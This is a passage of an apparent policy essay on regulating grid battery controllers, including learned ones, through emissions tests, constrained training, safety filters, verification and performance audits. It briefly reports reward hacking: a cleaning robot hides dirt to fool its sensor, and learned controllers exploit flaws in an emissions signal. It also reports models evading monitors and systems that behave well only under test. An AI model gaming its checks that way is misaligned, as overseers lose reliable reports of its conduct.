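| Home, without solar panels | +5 |
| Commercial, with solar panels | −14 |
| Commercial, without solar panels | −3 |

The results for homes without solar panels show the risk of relying on design rules. The public model had predicted that batteries in these homes, on a suitable tariff, would cut emissions by an average of 7.67 kilograms. In 2023 they increased emissions by 5 kilograms. The comparison is inexact because the 2023 sample includes older projects and the emissions signal had changed. These batteries also make up only about 1% of home installations. But they were following the tariff's incentives by charging overnight and discharging in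 the expensive evening hours, and Verdant Associates found that overnight power was not clean enough for this to reduce emissions.

The tariff conditions specified when electricity had to be expensive but not when it had to be cheap. At Tesla's request, the Commission had added several tariffs for owners of electric cars to its approved list because they met the conditions. Verdant suspects that some home batteries with solar panels charged from the grid at night because such tariffs made overnight power cheap. It recommends that the Commission find ways to make batteries without solar panels reduce emissions, for example by having them follow the emissions signal.

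Evaluators have also compared actual operation with what would have been best for emissions. For the 2016 evaluation, Itron simulated 223 projects three times with perfect knowledge of the future, once to minimise the customer's bill, once the utility's costs and once carbon. Verdant made a similar comparison for home batteries in 2023. No real controller can match perfect foresight, but the meter readings alone suggest a lot of unused potential. On summer weekdays, home batteries with solar panels discharged only about 42% of their capacity, and only 60% of that came out in the expensive hours from 4 to 9 p.m. Most were just covering their own household's consumption. Part of this gap probably reflects many owners' preference for keeping some energy in reserve for a power cut, rather than poor control.

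### How much of the improvement came from the rule

The batteries cut emissions by an estimated 19,094 tonnes compared with having no batteries, but this figure does not measure the effect of the 2019 rules. Measuring that would require knowing how the same batteries would have behaved under the old rules with the tariffs and solar panels of 2023.

Home batteries began to reduce emissions in 2019, before the new rules took effect. Companies may have acted early because they knew stricter rules were coming, but other changes also encouraged lower emissions. In 2017 the Commission approved new tariffs for San Diego Gas & Electric customers, with a peak from 4 to 9 p.m. and very cheap daytime periods in spring. The other big utilities had similar plans. Software that minimised bills could respond by shifting battery discharge to the evening, even without emissions in its objective.

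Solar panels mattered at least as much. By the end of 2023, about 99% of the programme's home batteries had them. A battery had qualified for a federal tax credit only if it took at least 75% of its energy from the panels, until Congress dropped that condition. So for some years, a tax rule that contained no emissions formula was probably a major reason home batteries charged at noon.

The accounting also depends on the baseline. If a home would have had solar panels anyway, charging the battery at noon uses power that the home could have sent to the grid, so the charging should count at the grid's marginal emissions rate. If the panels exist because of the programme's subsidy, an evaluator could also credit the programme with the clean power they produce. Itron's evaluation treated these as separate cases.

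Changes to the signal make it even harder to compare years. Verdant Associates attributes much of the variation in one chart to new assumptions behind the marginal emissions rates. Verdant says this in a passage about generators such as fuel cells but cites the chart for batteries, so it isn't certain which results it meant, though the same signal is used to score both.

The best evidence for the rules comes from the commercial batteries. They had increased emissions for years, and Verdant credits their improvement partly to newer projects that discharged mostly in the evening. Those are the projects that stood to lose money under the 2019 decision. But they also had newer tariffs and more solar panels, so the evidence supports the view that the rule helped but doesn't show how much.

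### Would it work for learned controllers?

The published documents do not show whether any of the companies used a learned controller. Most of the behaviour that Itron and Verdant describe is what one would expect from ordinary bill-minimising software or a simple household setting. The emissions test would apply unchanged to a neural network, because it needs only the times and amounts of charging and discharging. A company would therefore lose money when its batteries raised emissions, even if it kept its controller's reward function secret.

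A learned policy might not respond to new prices as an ordinary optimiser does. An ordinary optimiser takes the tariff as an input and solves the problem again, so when the expensive hours move from the afternoon to the evening, it can shift its discharging the same night. A learned policy may have no input for the tariff. If it was trained when the peak began at noon, it could keep discharging at noon, losing its owner money, until someone retrained it. Similarly, the $1 penalty would not affect a controller trained without it. The monthly emissions feedback that the Commission requires for new commercial projects during the payment years would at least alert the owner.

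A learned controller that did train on the penalty could become very good at satisfying the formula. It might save exactly 5 kilograms and stop, which the rule allows. It might also find hours when the signal showed zero emissions although a gas plant was marginal, and charge in those hours whenever it could. An ordinary optimiser given the same signal would do this too. In either case the battery would pass the test, and an auditor could find the error only by checking the signal against the plants that had actually changed their output.

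## Controlling the design before connection

California's regulator could wait a year, use meter data to calculate how a battery had affected emissions, and then reduce a payment. That delay is acceptable when the harm is a few tonnes of CO2. But if a controller overloads a power line, the line may fail within minutes, and customers lose power before anyone has read a meter. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that rules for software that controls physical processes tend to focus on testing and certification before use. Their example is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which includes what is in effect a driving test for self-driving vehicles.

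### An emissions cap and the price inside it

Suppose a regulator says that a battery may add no more than a certain amount of CO2. An engineer can build this limit into training by posing a constrained problem:

```
maximise     J_r(π) = E[ Σ r_t ]            expected reward
subject to   J_e(π) = E[ Σ e_t ]  ≤  B      expected emissions within the cap
```

As before, π is the policy and r_t the reward. The CO2 that the controller's action adds in interval t is e_t, and B is the cap. E stands for an average over everything that might happen, such as different weather and prices. Most training methods maximise a single score and have no place for a separate limit, so engineers usually turn the limit into a price. They introduce a multiplier, λ, and train the controller on

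```
L(π, λ)  =  J_r(π) − λ·( J_e(π) − B )
```

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for learning controllers on simulated power systems, uses this form. While λ stays the same, λB is a constant that no action can change, so the controller simply maximises the sum of r_t − λ·e_t. If the reward is in dollars and emissions are in tonnes, λ is a carbon price in dollars per tonne. The engineer doesn't choose it, however. The training program raises λ when emissions exceed the allowance and lowers it when there is room to spare:

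```
λ_(k+1)  =  max( 0,  λ_k + η·(E_k − b) )
```

E_k is the CO2 added in period k, b is the allowance for that period, and η sets how fast the price moves.

The coal-charging trade described earlier earned $31 and added 0.56 tonnes of CO2. Suppose a battery can either make that trade or stay idle each night, and the cap allows an average of 0.14 tonnes a night. It earns the most within the cap by trading one night in four, for an average of $7.75 a night. If λ starts at zero and rises by $20 for each tonne above the cap, the controller trades every night for the first week, and λ rises by $8.40 a night. On the eighth night λ is $58.80, which is above the trade's break-even price of about $55, so the controller stays idle. Each idle night lowers λ by $2.80. After two idle nights the controller trades again, and from then on it trades every fourth night.

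*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that, if some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the multiplier form at the right prices gives a value equal to the best reward obtainable within the limits. In the example, the right price is $55.36 a tonne, and multiplying it by the allowance of 0.14 tonnes gives the same $7.75.

Knowing the right price does not guarantee the right behaviour. With λ held at $53, the battery trades every night and emits four times its allowance. At $56 it never trades, and at exactly $55.36 every mixture of trading and waiting scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in another. No fixed set of weights ensures that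 it learns to do this. The paper's solution is to train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and to keep updating the multipliers while the controller operates. The problem would be milder on a real grid, because some nights are more profitable than others and at a fixed price the battery would trade only on the best ones.

Engineers sometimes stop updating the multipliers once training ends. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) tunes a separate multiplier for each type of limit during training, then freezes them all to obtain a stable policy. A regulator may prefer this because the controller will run with the same multipliers it had at inspection. But freezing turns the limits into fixed penalties, and the guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved no longer applies. If the multipliers keep changing, the guarantee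 holds under the proof's assumptions, but an inspector cannot know before connection what carbon price the controller will use next winter.

### Averages, penalties and hard limits

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues guarantee that the long-run average will meet the limit. The battery in the example emitted 3.92 tonnes in its first seven nights, when its allowance was 0.98. Its total excess never goes much above 3 tonnes, which hardly matters over several years. Meeting the limit on average is fine for CO2, since a tonne emitted on Monday does about as much harm as one emitted on Friday.

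A limit on average load is useless for protecting a power line. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts that carries 60 megawatts for 23 hours and 160 for one hour has an average load of 64 megawatts, but it may well fail. Limits on expected values are looser still, because they average over possible futures. A cap of 50 tonnes a year on the expected value permits a controller that adds 40 tonnes in nine years out of ten and 140 in the tenth. Dai and colleagues warn that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings, where rare conditions can account for most of the cost to society.

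A regulator can also make the opposite mistake of applying a moment-by-moment limit to a harm that builds up slowly. If a rule forbade adding any emissions at any time, a battery could never charge from a gas plant at night to displace a coal plant in the evening. With the emission rates and losses used earlier, doing so saves 0.365 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour charged.

The rule must also specify whether the controller may ever break the limit in exchange for a penalty. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), multiplier methods are the most common approach in this field, but they cannot guarantee that a controller strictly obeys its limits, and the controller may oscillate around them. A limit can even turn back into a fixed penalty during training. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (2026), a controller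 learns to charge cars without overloading transformers, and the penalty for an overload adjusts automatically up to a maximum. Once the penalty reaches that maximum, it works like an ordinary fixed penalty, and the controller may accept some overloads when the benefit outweighs it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) compares penalties and hard caps in a toy world of 25 squares. A cleaning robot earns reward from a sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for hiding dirt or finishing with an undelivered piece. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces but ended the run holding a third,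 so the penalty had not removed every exploit.

Osei also proved that in this world the sensor's score always equals the true score plus the number of exploits. A hard cap of, say, one exploit would therefore keep the true score within one point of the sensor's score in every run. The experiments did not include such a cap. The proof depends on knowing every possible way to cheat, which is feasible in a world of 25 squares but much less feasible on a power grid.

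One of the methods in *PowerZooJax* looks more suitable for a yearly emissions cap than a price alone, because it shows the controller at every step how much of its allowance is left. A battery controller could then learn to save some of its allowance for the winter.

### Filters that correct an action

Where a limit has to hold at every moment, engineers can put a safety filter between the trained policy and the equipment. The filter replaces each proposed action with the nearest permitted one:

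```
minimise     ‖ u − u_proposed ‖²
subject to   g(u, s) ≤ 0
```

The vector u contains the settings that the filter sends to the equipment, s is the measured state of the grid, and g expresses the limits. If the limits permit the proposed action, the filter passes it through unchanged.

Suppose two batteries share a transformer with 70 kilowatts to spare, and the controller proposes charging them at 60 and 40 kilowatts. The filter reduces these rates to the nearest permitted pair, 45 and 25. The transformer stays within its limit whatever the controller's objective and however badly its training went. This is a big attraction for regulators because an engineer can read the filter, a fairly short piece of conventional code, without having to analyse the neural network.

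The way the filter measures distance still affects how much each battery loses. Cutting both batteries by 15 kilowatts takes 25% of the first one's power and 37.5% of the second's. If the engineer measured distance in a way that cut both by the same proportion, the batteries would get 42 and 28 kilowatts. Both results protect the transformer, but the limit alone doesn't determine which is fairer.

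A filter also relies on a model of the grid to predict how the flow on a line will respond to an action, and the prediction may be wrong if a sensor has failed or someone has opened a switch. Sometimes no permitted action exists. If the controller has emptied its battery by five o'clock, for example, the filter cannot make it supply power at six. Engineers can reduce this risk with limits that account for later needs, such as a minimum level of charge before the evening.

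Filters work much better for voltages and line flows than for yearly emissions. Voltages and flows respond almost immediately, known equations describe the response, and sensors can check it. No single charge uses up a yearly emissions allowance. Suppose the cap is 50 tonnes a year and the battery would make its 0.56-tonne trade every night. A filter that tracks only the running total will allow the first 89 trades and block the next one, on 31 March. For the rest of the year the battery cannot add emissions unless it first saves some, even if the grid badly needs it during a cold week in December. Dividing the cap into equal daily allowances of 0.137 tonnes would not help, because the filter would then block the trade every night, although the cap has room for it about one night in four. The filter would also need the current marginal emissions rate and a forecast for the evening, and no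 sensor measures either. A sensible design would use a filter for the physical limits and a price or a running budget for carbon.

### Proving what a neural network will not do

A regulator might instead ask for proof that the controller will never propose a forbidden action. Formal verification, which engineers widely use in safety-critical systems, checks mathematically that a model of a system has a certain property. For a neural network, this means showing that its outputs stay within limits for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot show this. If a controller passes 5,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.06% of the time. A year contains 105,120 five-minute intervals, so that failure rate would still allow about 63 failures a year.

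Many neural networks are built from units, called neurons, that add up their inputs and output the sum or zero, whichever is larger. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any given pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a simple linear formula. A verifier could in principle check every pattern, but a network with 750 neurons has up to 2^750 patterns.

Newer methods calculate bounds instead. For example, if two inputs x and y both lie between 0.6 and 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, x − y) cannot exceed 0.4, and neither can one that outputs max(0, y − x). Adding these limits gives a bound of 0.8 on the sum of the two outputs. This bound is correct but loose, because the outputs are never both positive and the true maximum of their sum is 0.4. The verifier can tighten the bound by treating the cases x ≥ y and x < y separately, but this takes more computing time. In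 a large network, the looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) obtained the first exact worst-case guarantees for neural networks that predict the solution of a simplified, linear dispatch problem. Guarantees for the full equations, which include voltage, proved much harder to obtain. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) quotes researchers who could not find the worst line overload within five hours on a grid with 39 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect).

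Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified neural networks for much bigger grids, with 57 to 793 buses, in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons and learned to imitate a conventional optimiser. Given the demand at every bus, it predicted the cheapest safe way to run the grid. Some networks predicted generator settings and others the voltage at every bus, from which the verifier could calculate everything else. The researchers trained each network both in the ordinary way and with an extra penalty on the worst violation that a fast verifier could not rule out.

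The table gives their results for the networks that predicted voltages. It shows how far a voltage might go beyond its limit, as a fraction of normal voltage.

| Buses | Neurons per layer | Worst in 5,000 tests, with extra penalty | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, with extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
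| 793 | 250 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The penalty helped greatly and lengthened training by at most 42%. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier also proved that the network would never overload a line. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operational constraints as verified, meaning that they found a ceiling for every violation, but most of the ceilings are above zero. A possible excess of 35% of normal voltage is far too large for a working grid. The maximum voltages that Spain and Portugal allowed before the Iberian blackout differed by less than 4%. The true worst case may be far below the ceiling, since the verifier ran out of time on the harder calculations, but a regulator could not rely on that.

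The range of inputs a proof covers matters as much as its result. Here every customer's demand lay between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed that range, the ceilings for the networks that predicted generator settings fell almost to zero, but by the end of the experiment the range had shrunk to a single point at 80%, where a proof is worth very little. The proofs also treat each moment separately, so they do not cover how fast a generator may change its output, which Giraud and colleagues leave for future work. Proofs for a battery would need the same extension, because what a battery can do at any moment depends on what it did earlier.

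Verification and filters can handle different constraints. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clamp generator settings to their limits, whereas voltages and line flows need stronger guarantees because nobody sets them directly. But even a perfect proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so a network could provably respect every voltage limit on the grid and still charge its battery from coal every night.

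### Documents, inspections and simulator tests

To find that sort of problem, a regulator could ask the owner to disclose the objective. A useful disclosure would include the reward formula with its weights and units, any rescaling, the inputs, the training data or simulator, and the thresholds and hand-written rules outside the reward. An engineer with this information could spot a missing carbon term in an afternoon.

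Publishing the source code would probably achieve less. *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this may add little to anyone's understanding, and that people can manipulate explanation tools outside scientific settings. Even a complete and honest file describes how the company trained the controller, and the trained policy may behave differently from what that description suggests.

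The owner may not have all this information. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge of an AI system's risks is spread across its supply chain. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and users may not know its weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks arise only when one company's product is combined with another's. A household with a battery might depend on a manufacturer, a software company and an electricity retailer, so a rule that made the household solely responsible for disclosure would produce very little information.

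Confidential review can protect trade secrets. An independent engineer, working on the same terms as California's consultants, could examine a controller's reward and code and tell the regulator whether they meet the requirements. But the public has to trust the reviewer, and the company may later install different software. The regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version so that an inspector could later check whether the battery was still running it.

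The regulator can also run the controller in a simulator. Shen and colleagues recommend that developers test AI systems on several independent datasets, include enough hard cases, and report results separately for cases that do and do not resemble the training data. For a battery, the unfamiliar cases might include storms, new tariffs and sudden changes in fuel prices. The simulation would expose the controller that learned to charge on cheap nights instead of windy ones only if the tester thought to include a calm, cheap night.

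Controllers that work well individually may still cause problems when they share a grid. Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy innovation organisation, warns that algorithms with conflicting objectives could make parts of the network oscillate, and that an error in one could set off a feedback loop. It recommends a shared testing environment. A realistic test would run thousands of copies of a controller alongside its competitors' products, so rival companies would have to allow their software to run in the same simulator.

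Developers can cheat in tests, too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A grid simulator that differs from the real network in some obvious way would let a dishonest developer do the same.

### What a partial explanation is worth

Even with good access, a regulator will never understand everything a large neural network does. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what a regulator gains by seeing only a short summary. In their model, a company chooses a prediction algorithm that is too complicated to describe in full. The regulator sees a simple linear approximation based on a few variables, and can dictate what that approximation must look like. Under certain assumptions, including that the regulator knows the data as well as the company does, Blattner and colleagues show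 that the algorithm will be

```
f(x)  =  x_S · β_regulator  +  r_company(x)
```

Here x_S contains the variables in the summary, β_regulator contains the effects the regulator demands for them, and r_company is everything else. The company obeys the regulator on the part the summary covers and chooses the rest freely.

Suppose a battery charges 30 megawatts faster when power is cheap, and 10 megawatts faster when coal is the marginal fuel, because coal-heavy nights tend to come before expensive evenings. Assume also that cheap power is equally common whether or not coal is the marginal fuel. If the summary reports only the effect of price, the regulator can change that effect but not the effect of coal. If the summary also reports the effect of coal, the regulator can require that effect to be zero and still let the company respond to prices.

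So the choice of variables in the summary matters a great deal. Many explanation tools are designed to capture as much of an algorithm's average behaviour as possible. For a battery, they would probably include the price and could easily miss the coal. Blattner and colleagues find that regulators do better with a targeted summary, which focuses on where the company's interests differ from the public's.

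The test case was consumer lending, with a credit-scoring algorithm that used over 500 variables and data on more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Rules based on a general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and rules based on a targeted one reduced it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model cut the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

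This is encouraging for grid regulators, who have a fairly good idea of where interests diverge. They could ask how a battery's charging varies with marginal emissions, or with the load on the local transformer. But a loan decision is a single prediction, whereas a battery's choices affect what it can do later. A summary of individual actions may therefore miss a pattern that develops over a day. The model also assumes the summary is accurate.

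The case against simple algorithms is probably weaker on a grid as well. Blattner and colleagues find that full transparency can be best when it reduces performance only slightly, or when the two sides' interests differ widely. The transparent alternative for a battery is an ordinary optimisation program, which is much more capable than a regression on a few variables. If it earns nearly as much as a neural network, a regulator would lose little by insisting on it. A regulator could reasonably require companies to show that comparison before it approves anything harder to interpret.

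### Two rules for millions of small devices

Grid authorities have written design rules for automatic equipment for decades. One of the most instructive applied to solar inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. In the mid-2000s, German rules required inverters on low-voltage networks to disconnect at once if the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This seemed sensible because a high frequency means there is too much supply, and solar panels then produced so little that losing all of them would hardly have mattered.

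By the end of 2011 Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar panels, most of them on low-voltage networks. On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency, to 50.2 hertz, could have disconnected many gigawatts at once. Continental Europe's grid keeps about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses, so a modest surplus of power could have turned into a severe shortage. The frequency had risen past 50.2 hertz before. When the European grid split into three parts in November 2006, the frequency in the north-east briefly went above 51 hertz. The split happened at about ten at night, so there was no solar output to lose.

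Germany changed the rule so that new inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 hertz, by 40% for each additional hertz. At 50.7 hertz, panels producing 10 gigawatts would cut 2 gigawatts instead of all 10. In 2012 the government also ordered a refit of more than 300,000 existing systems. Cost estimates ranged from about €65 million to €175 million, and electricity customers paid for the refit.

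The rule was public and simple, and every inverter would have followed it exactly. The people who wrote it had considered what one inverter should do, but the danger came from hundreds of thousands of them doing it at once.

Since June 2022, new home and workplace car chargers sold in Great Britain have had to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their power, so that they don't all switch at once. Drivers can override the delay. Suppose a million chargers of 7 kilowatts each are waiting for a cheap tariff to begin at 11 p.m. Without the delay, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts at once. The delay spreads that increase over ten minutes, at about 700 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations and batteries some time to respond. The rule works equally well whether the charging software minimises bills or emissions, and it makes almost no difference to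 the driver.

The delay does much less for a local transformer, such as the one that 60 cars overloaded in the earlier example. All 60 will have started charging by 11.10 p.m. and will keep overloading it until 2 a.m. The delay slows the rise in demand without lowering the peak. Preventing the overload would require limiting the cars' combined power or staggering their charging through the night.

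### The regulator's own specification problem

Critics can object that design rules only shift the problem of specifying a goal to the regulator. The regulator has to set the number of tonnes in an emissions cap and decide how to count them, define "nearest" for a filter, and choose which property a proof must establish. Regulators also choose badly. Batteries that raised emissions passed California's efficiency standard, and the German rule endangered the grid it was supposed to protect. A regulator's mistake can also do more damage than one company's, because every manufacturer has to copy it.

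It is easier to say what a controller must not do than everything it should do. A regulator can forbid overloading a line without deciding how much reliability is worth compared with cost or carbon. This argument is convincing for physical limits, since engineers know roughly when a line will overheat, but much less so for yearly emissions or for who loses power in a shortage, because no equation gives the right answer.

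For those questions, the better reply is Hintze and Dunn's argument that writing any control software means settling political conflicts with numbers. If the regulator doesn't choose the number, an engineer at a battery company will, and probably nobody outside the company will hear about it. A public number can still be wrong, but other people have a chance to find the mistake. When California's regulator proposed an emissions threshold, companies and utilities could argue that it was too strict or too lenient. German engineers could read the 50.2 hertz rule, work out what it would do with 25 gigawatts of solar power, and get it changed before it caused a blackout.

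Another reply, suggested by Blattner and colleagues' work, is that the regulator need not specify the whole objective. It can write rules only for cases where profit and the public interest conflict, and otherwise let the company decide how to make money. This requires knowing where they conflict. Before 2016, California's regulator implicitly assumed that retail prices would keep profit aligned with the public interest.

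Regulators can also make their mistakes cheaper to correct by requiring that settings can be changed remotely. Germany's refit was expensive partly because so many inverters needed individual attention. Britain's rule requires that a charger's maximum delay can be lengthened remotely from 10 minutes to 30. In the example of a million chargers, that would slow the rise in demand from 700 megawatts a minute to about 233. But a channel that can change a setting on a million chargers would be very useful to an attacker.

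## Monitoring behaviour in operation

A design rule works only if somebody foresees the harm. A regulator can also let a controller connect to the grid, then measure what happens and hold the owner responsible for the result. Such rules, which lawyers call performance standards, set an outcome, such as a maximum amount of pollution, and leave the method to the firm. California's emissions test for batteries is an example.

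As in California, such a rule needs only meter readings, so the owner can keep its software secret and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite the rule when somebody invents a new kind of controller. The rule also covers software updates. If an update makes a battery dirtier in March, that month's readings will show it, whereas a design approval from January would cover a program no longer in use.

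Performance standards also let companies look for the cheapest way to comply. A design standard that required efficient inverters would make every company buy hardware, even one that could have cut more emissions just by charging at noon. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than design standards. But the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in his Regulatory Review essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, calls this superiority largely theoretical, because we know surprisingly little about how performance standards work in practice.

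### From meter reading to penalty

A hypothetical company runs batteries in 1,000 homes. The local substation is close to its limit, and the regulator wants the batteries to lower demand in the evening. The regulator doesn't know whether the software maximises trading profit, minimises bills or does something else.

It first has to choose a measure, and picks average demand between 5 and 8 p.m. The main risk is that the measure leaves out part of the goal. A fleet could cut the average and then recharge every battery at 8.05, creating a new peak just after the measurement ends. Coglianese calls this mistake tunnel vision. American regulators, for example, once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning.

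The main error in metering is missing data. A fleet that reports 98% of the time sends no data for about 175 hours a year. Random gaps would do little harm, but communications tend to fail in storms, when the regulator most needs to know what the batteries did.

The regulator then has to estimate a baseline, meaning the demand there would have been without the controller. The effect is the difference between the two:

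```
reduction  =  baseline − metered demand
```

A simple baseline is the average demand over the previous ten working days. Suppose that average is 2.0 megawatts and tonight's demand is 1.6, an apparent reduction of 0.4. But tonight is mild, and demand would have been 1.8 without the batteries, so the weather accounts for half of the reduction. The company can also manipulate this baseline. If its batteries charge at an average of 0.5 kilowatts per home on the ten earlier evenings, they raise the baseline by 0.5 megawatts, and the company gets credit for a reduction when it stops charging them.

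A randomised comparison avoids both problems. Each evening the regulator picks half the homes at random, and their batteries stay idle while the company controls the rest. If the idle homes average 1.8 kilowatts and the others 1.6, the controller is probably responsible for the difference. With household demand varying by about 1.5 kilowatts from home to home, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.1 kilowatts on one evening and 0.02 over twenty. One weakness is that a battery left idle on Monday starts Tuesday fuller than it otherwise would. Another is that a single large battery has no comparison group.

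Attribution becomes harder when several companies share the same equipment. In the earlier example of car chargers, 60 cars drew 420 kilowatts and raised the load on a 400-kilowatt transformer to 520 kilowatts. Removing any one car would still have left the transformer overloaded, at 513 kilowatts, and ending the overload would have required removing 18. The regulator can divide the excess equally, which makes each car responsible for 2 kilowatts, but metering cannot verify this split because it is a convention.

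A stricter threshold passes fewer fleets that raise demand but fails more that lower it. Suppose the regulator judges the battery company on a single evening, with a standard error of 0.1 kilowatts per home, and accepts any measured reduction. A fleet that really raises demand by 0.05 kilowatts will pass about 31% of the time. If the regulator requires a measured reduction of 0.15 kilowatts, that fleet will pass 2% of the time, but a fleet that really lowers demand by 0.05 will fail 84% of the time. Measuring for twenty evenings lets the regulator reduce both errors, but people will still disagree about how strict the standard should be. Coglianese points out that businesses and environmental groups have both sued over American emissions standards.

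The last step is to set the penalty, and the usual mistake is to set it too low. If breaking the rule earns a company $50,000 a year and the regulator audits one fleet in four, a $50,000 fine has an expected cost of only $12,500. The fine must exceed $200,000 before a company that cares only about money would do better by complying.

### Good behaviour during the test

These steps are useful only if a controller behaves the same way when nobody is measuring. Some Volkswagen diesels, for example, ran clean only during official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

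The regulator had seen something similar in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test. The test averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture to improve responsiveness. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. They conclude that a performance rule can only be as effective as the test that verifies it.

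These tests took place in a laboratory, which left behaviour on the road unobserved. A meter that records every interval of the year leaves no such gap. But regulators often save money by auditing only a few weeks or a sample of homes, and a company that can predict which ones can behave differently the rest of the time or in the other homes. Unannounced audits are an inexpensive way to guard against this.

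Coglianese distinguishes cheating from "teaching to the test", in which a firm obeys the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. This need not involve deception. The battery fleet that recharges at 8.05 p.m. complies with its rule, and a learned controller could find that trick without anyone at the company asking it to. More generally, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalising only the misbehaviour a monitor detects during training can leave a model misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

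Coglianese (2017) still does not reject performance standards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, he asks regulators to scrutinise them and the alternatives equally carefully, including how each would be enforced.

### How long a clean record has to be

Everyday behaviour shows up quickly in meter readings, but major failures are too rare for that. Let q be the average number of major failures a controller causes per year. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through n years without one is e^(−qn). The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

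```
e^(−qn)  =  0.05
q        =  −ln(0.05) / n   ≈   3 / n
```

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster in the operating theatre. Applied to a grid controller, the rule divides 3 by the number of failure-free years to give the upper limit on its yearly failure rate at 95% confidence. After five failure-free years, a controller could still be causing 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. It has to run for about 30 years without a failure to show that it causes less than one every ten years. A regulator that wants 99.99% confidence needs about 92 years, because the factor of 3 rises to 9.2, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates for self-driving cars. If one failure occurs, the 30 years needed at 95% confidence become about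 47.

The 95% means that a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It does not mean that the controller is 95% likely to be safe. To calculate that probability, a regulator has to start with some belief about the controller before it runs.

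Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious way to do this. The regulator states only how confident it is, from inspections and proofs, that the controller meets an ambitious engineering goal. The method then assumes the worst starting beliefs that fit this statement. Written for years of failure-free operation, the resulting probability that the failure rate is below the limit q is at least

```
        θ·e^(−εn)
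─────────────────────────────
θ·e^(−εn)  +  (1 − θ)·e^(−qn)
```

where ε is the failure rate in the engineering goal and θ is the regulator's initial confidence that the controller meets it. Take a goal of one failure in 100 years and a limit of one in ten. If the regulator starts out 80% confident, it reaches 95% after about 17 failure-free years. If it starts at 50%, it needs 33.

So evidence about the design can shorten the wait considerably, but only if it is convincing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. On a grid, the safety filters described in the last section are an obvious candidate. But even 17 years is longer than many batteries last, and far longer than any company will keep the same software.

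### A hundred copies of one program

A company could try to collect the 30 years faster by running 100 copies of its controller, which would accumulate 30 controller-years in less than four months. But if those months were June to September, none of the copies would have been through a winter storm, and a fault that only a winter storm triggers would go undetected in all of them.

It helps to separate failures that affect one battery, such as a broken sensor, from those that affect every copy because of a shared software fault. A hundred copies running for a year provide 100 years of evidence about the first kind, with an upper bound of 0.03 failures per battery per year. For a fault that every copy would show in the same conditions, they provide only one year of evidence, and the upper bound is 3 failures a year. Shared failures are also much more dangerous, because losing one 20-megawatt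 battery hardly affects a grid, while losing 100 would remove 2,000 megawatts at once. Spreading the copies across regions with different weather and tariffs adds some independent evidence, though nobody can say exactly how much without knowing what triggers the fault.

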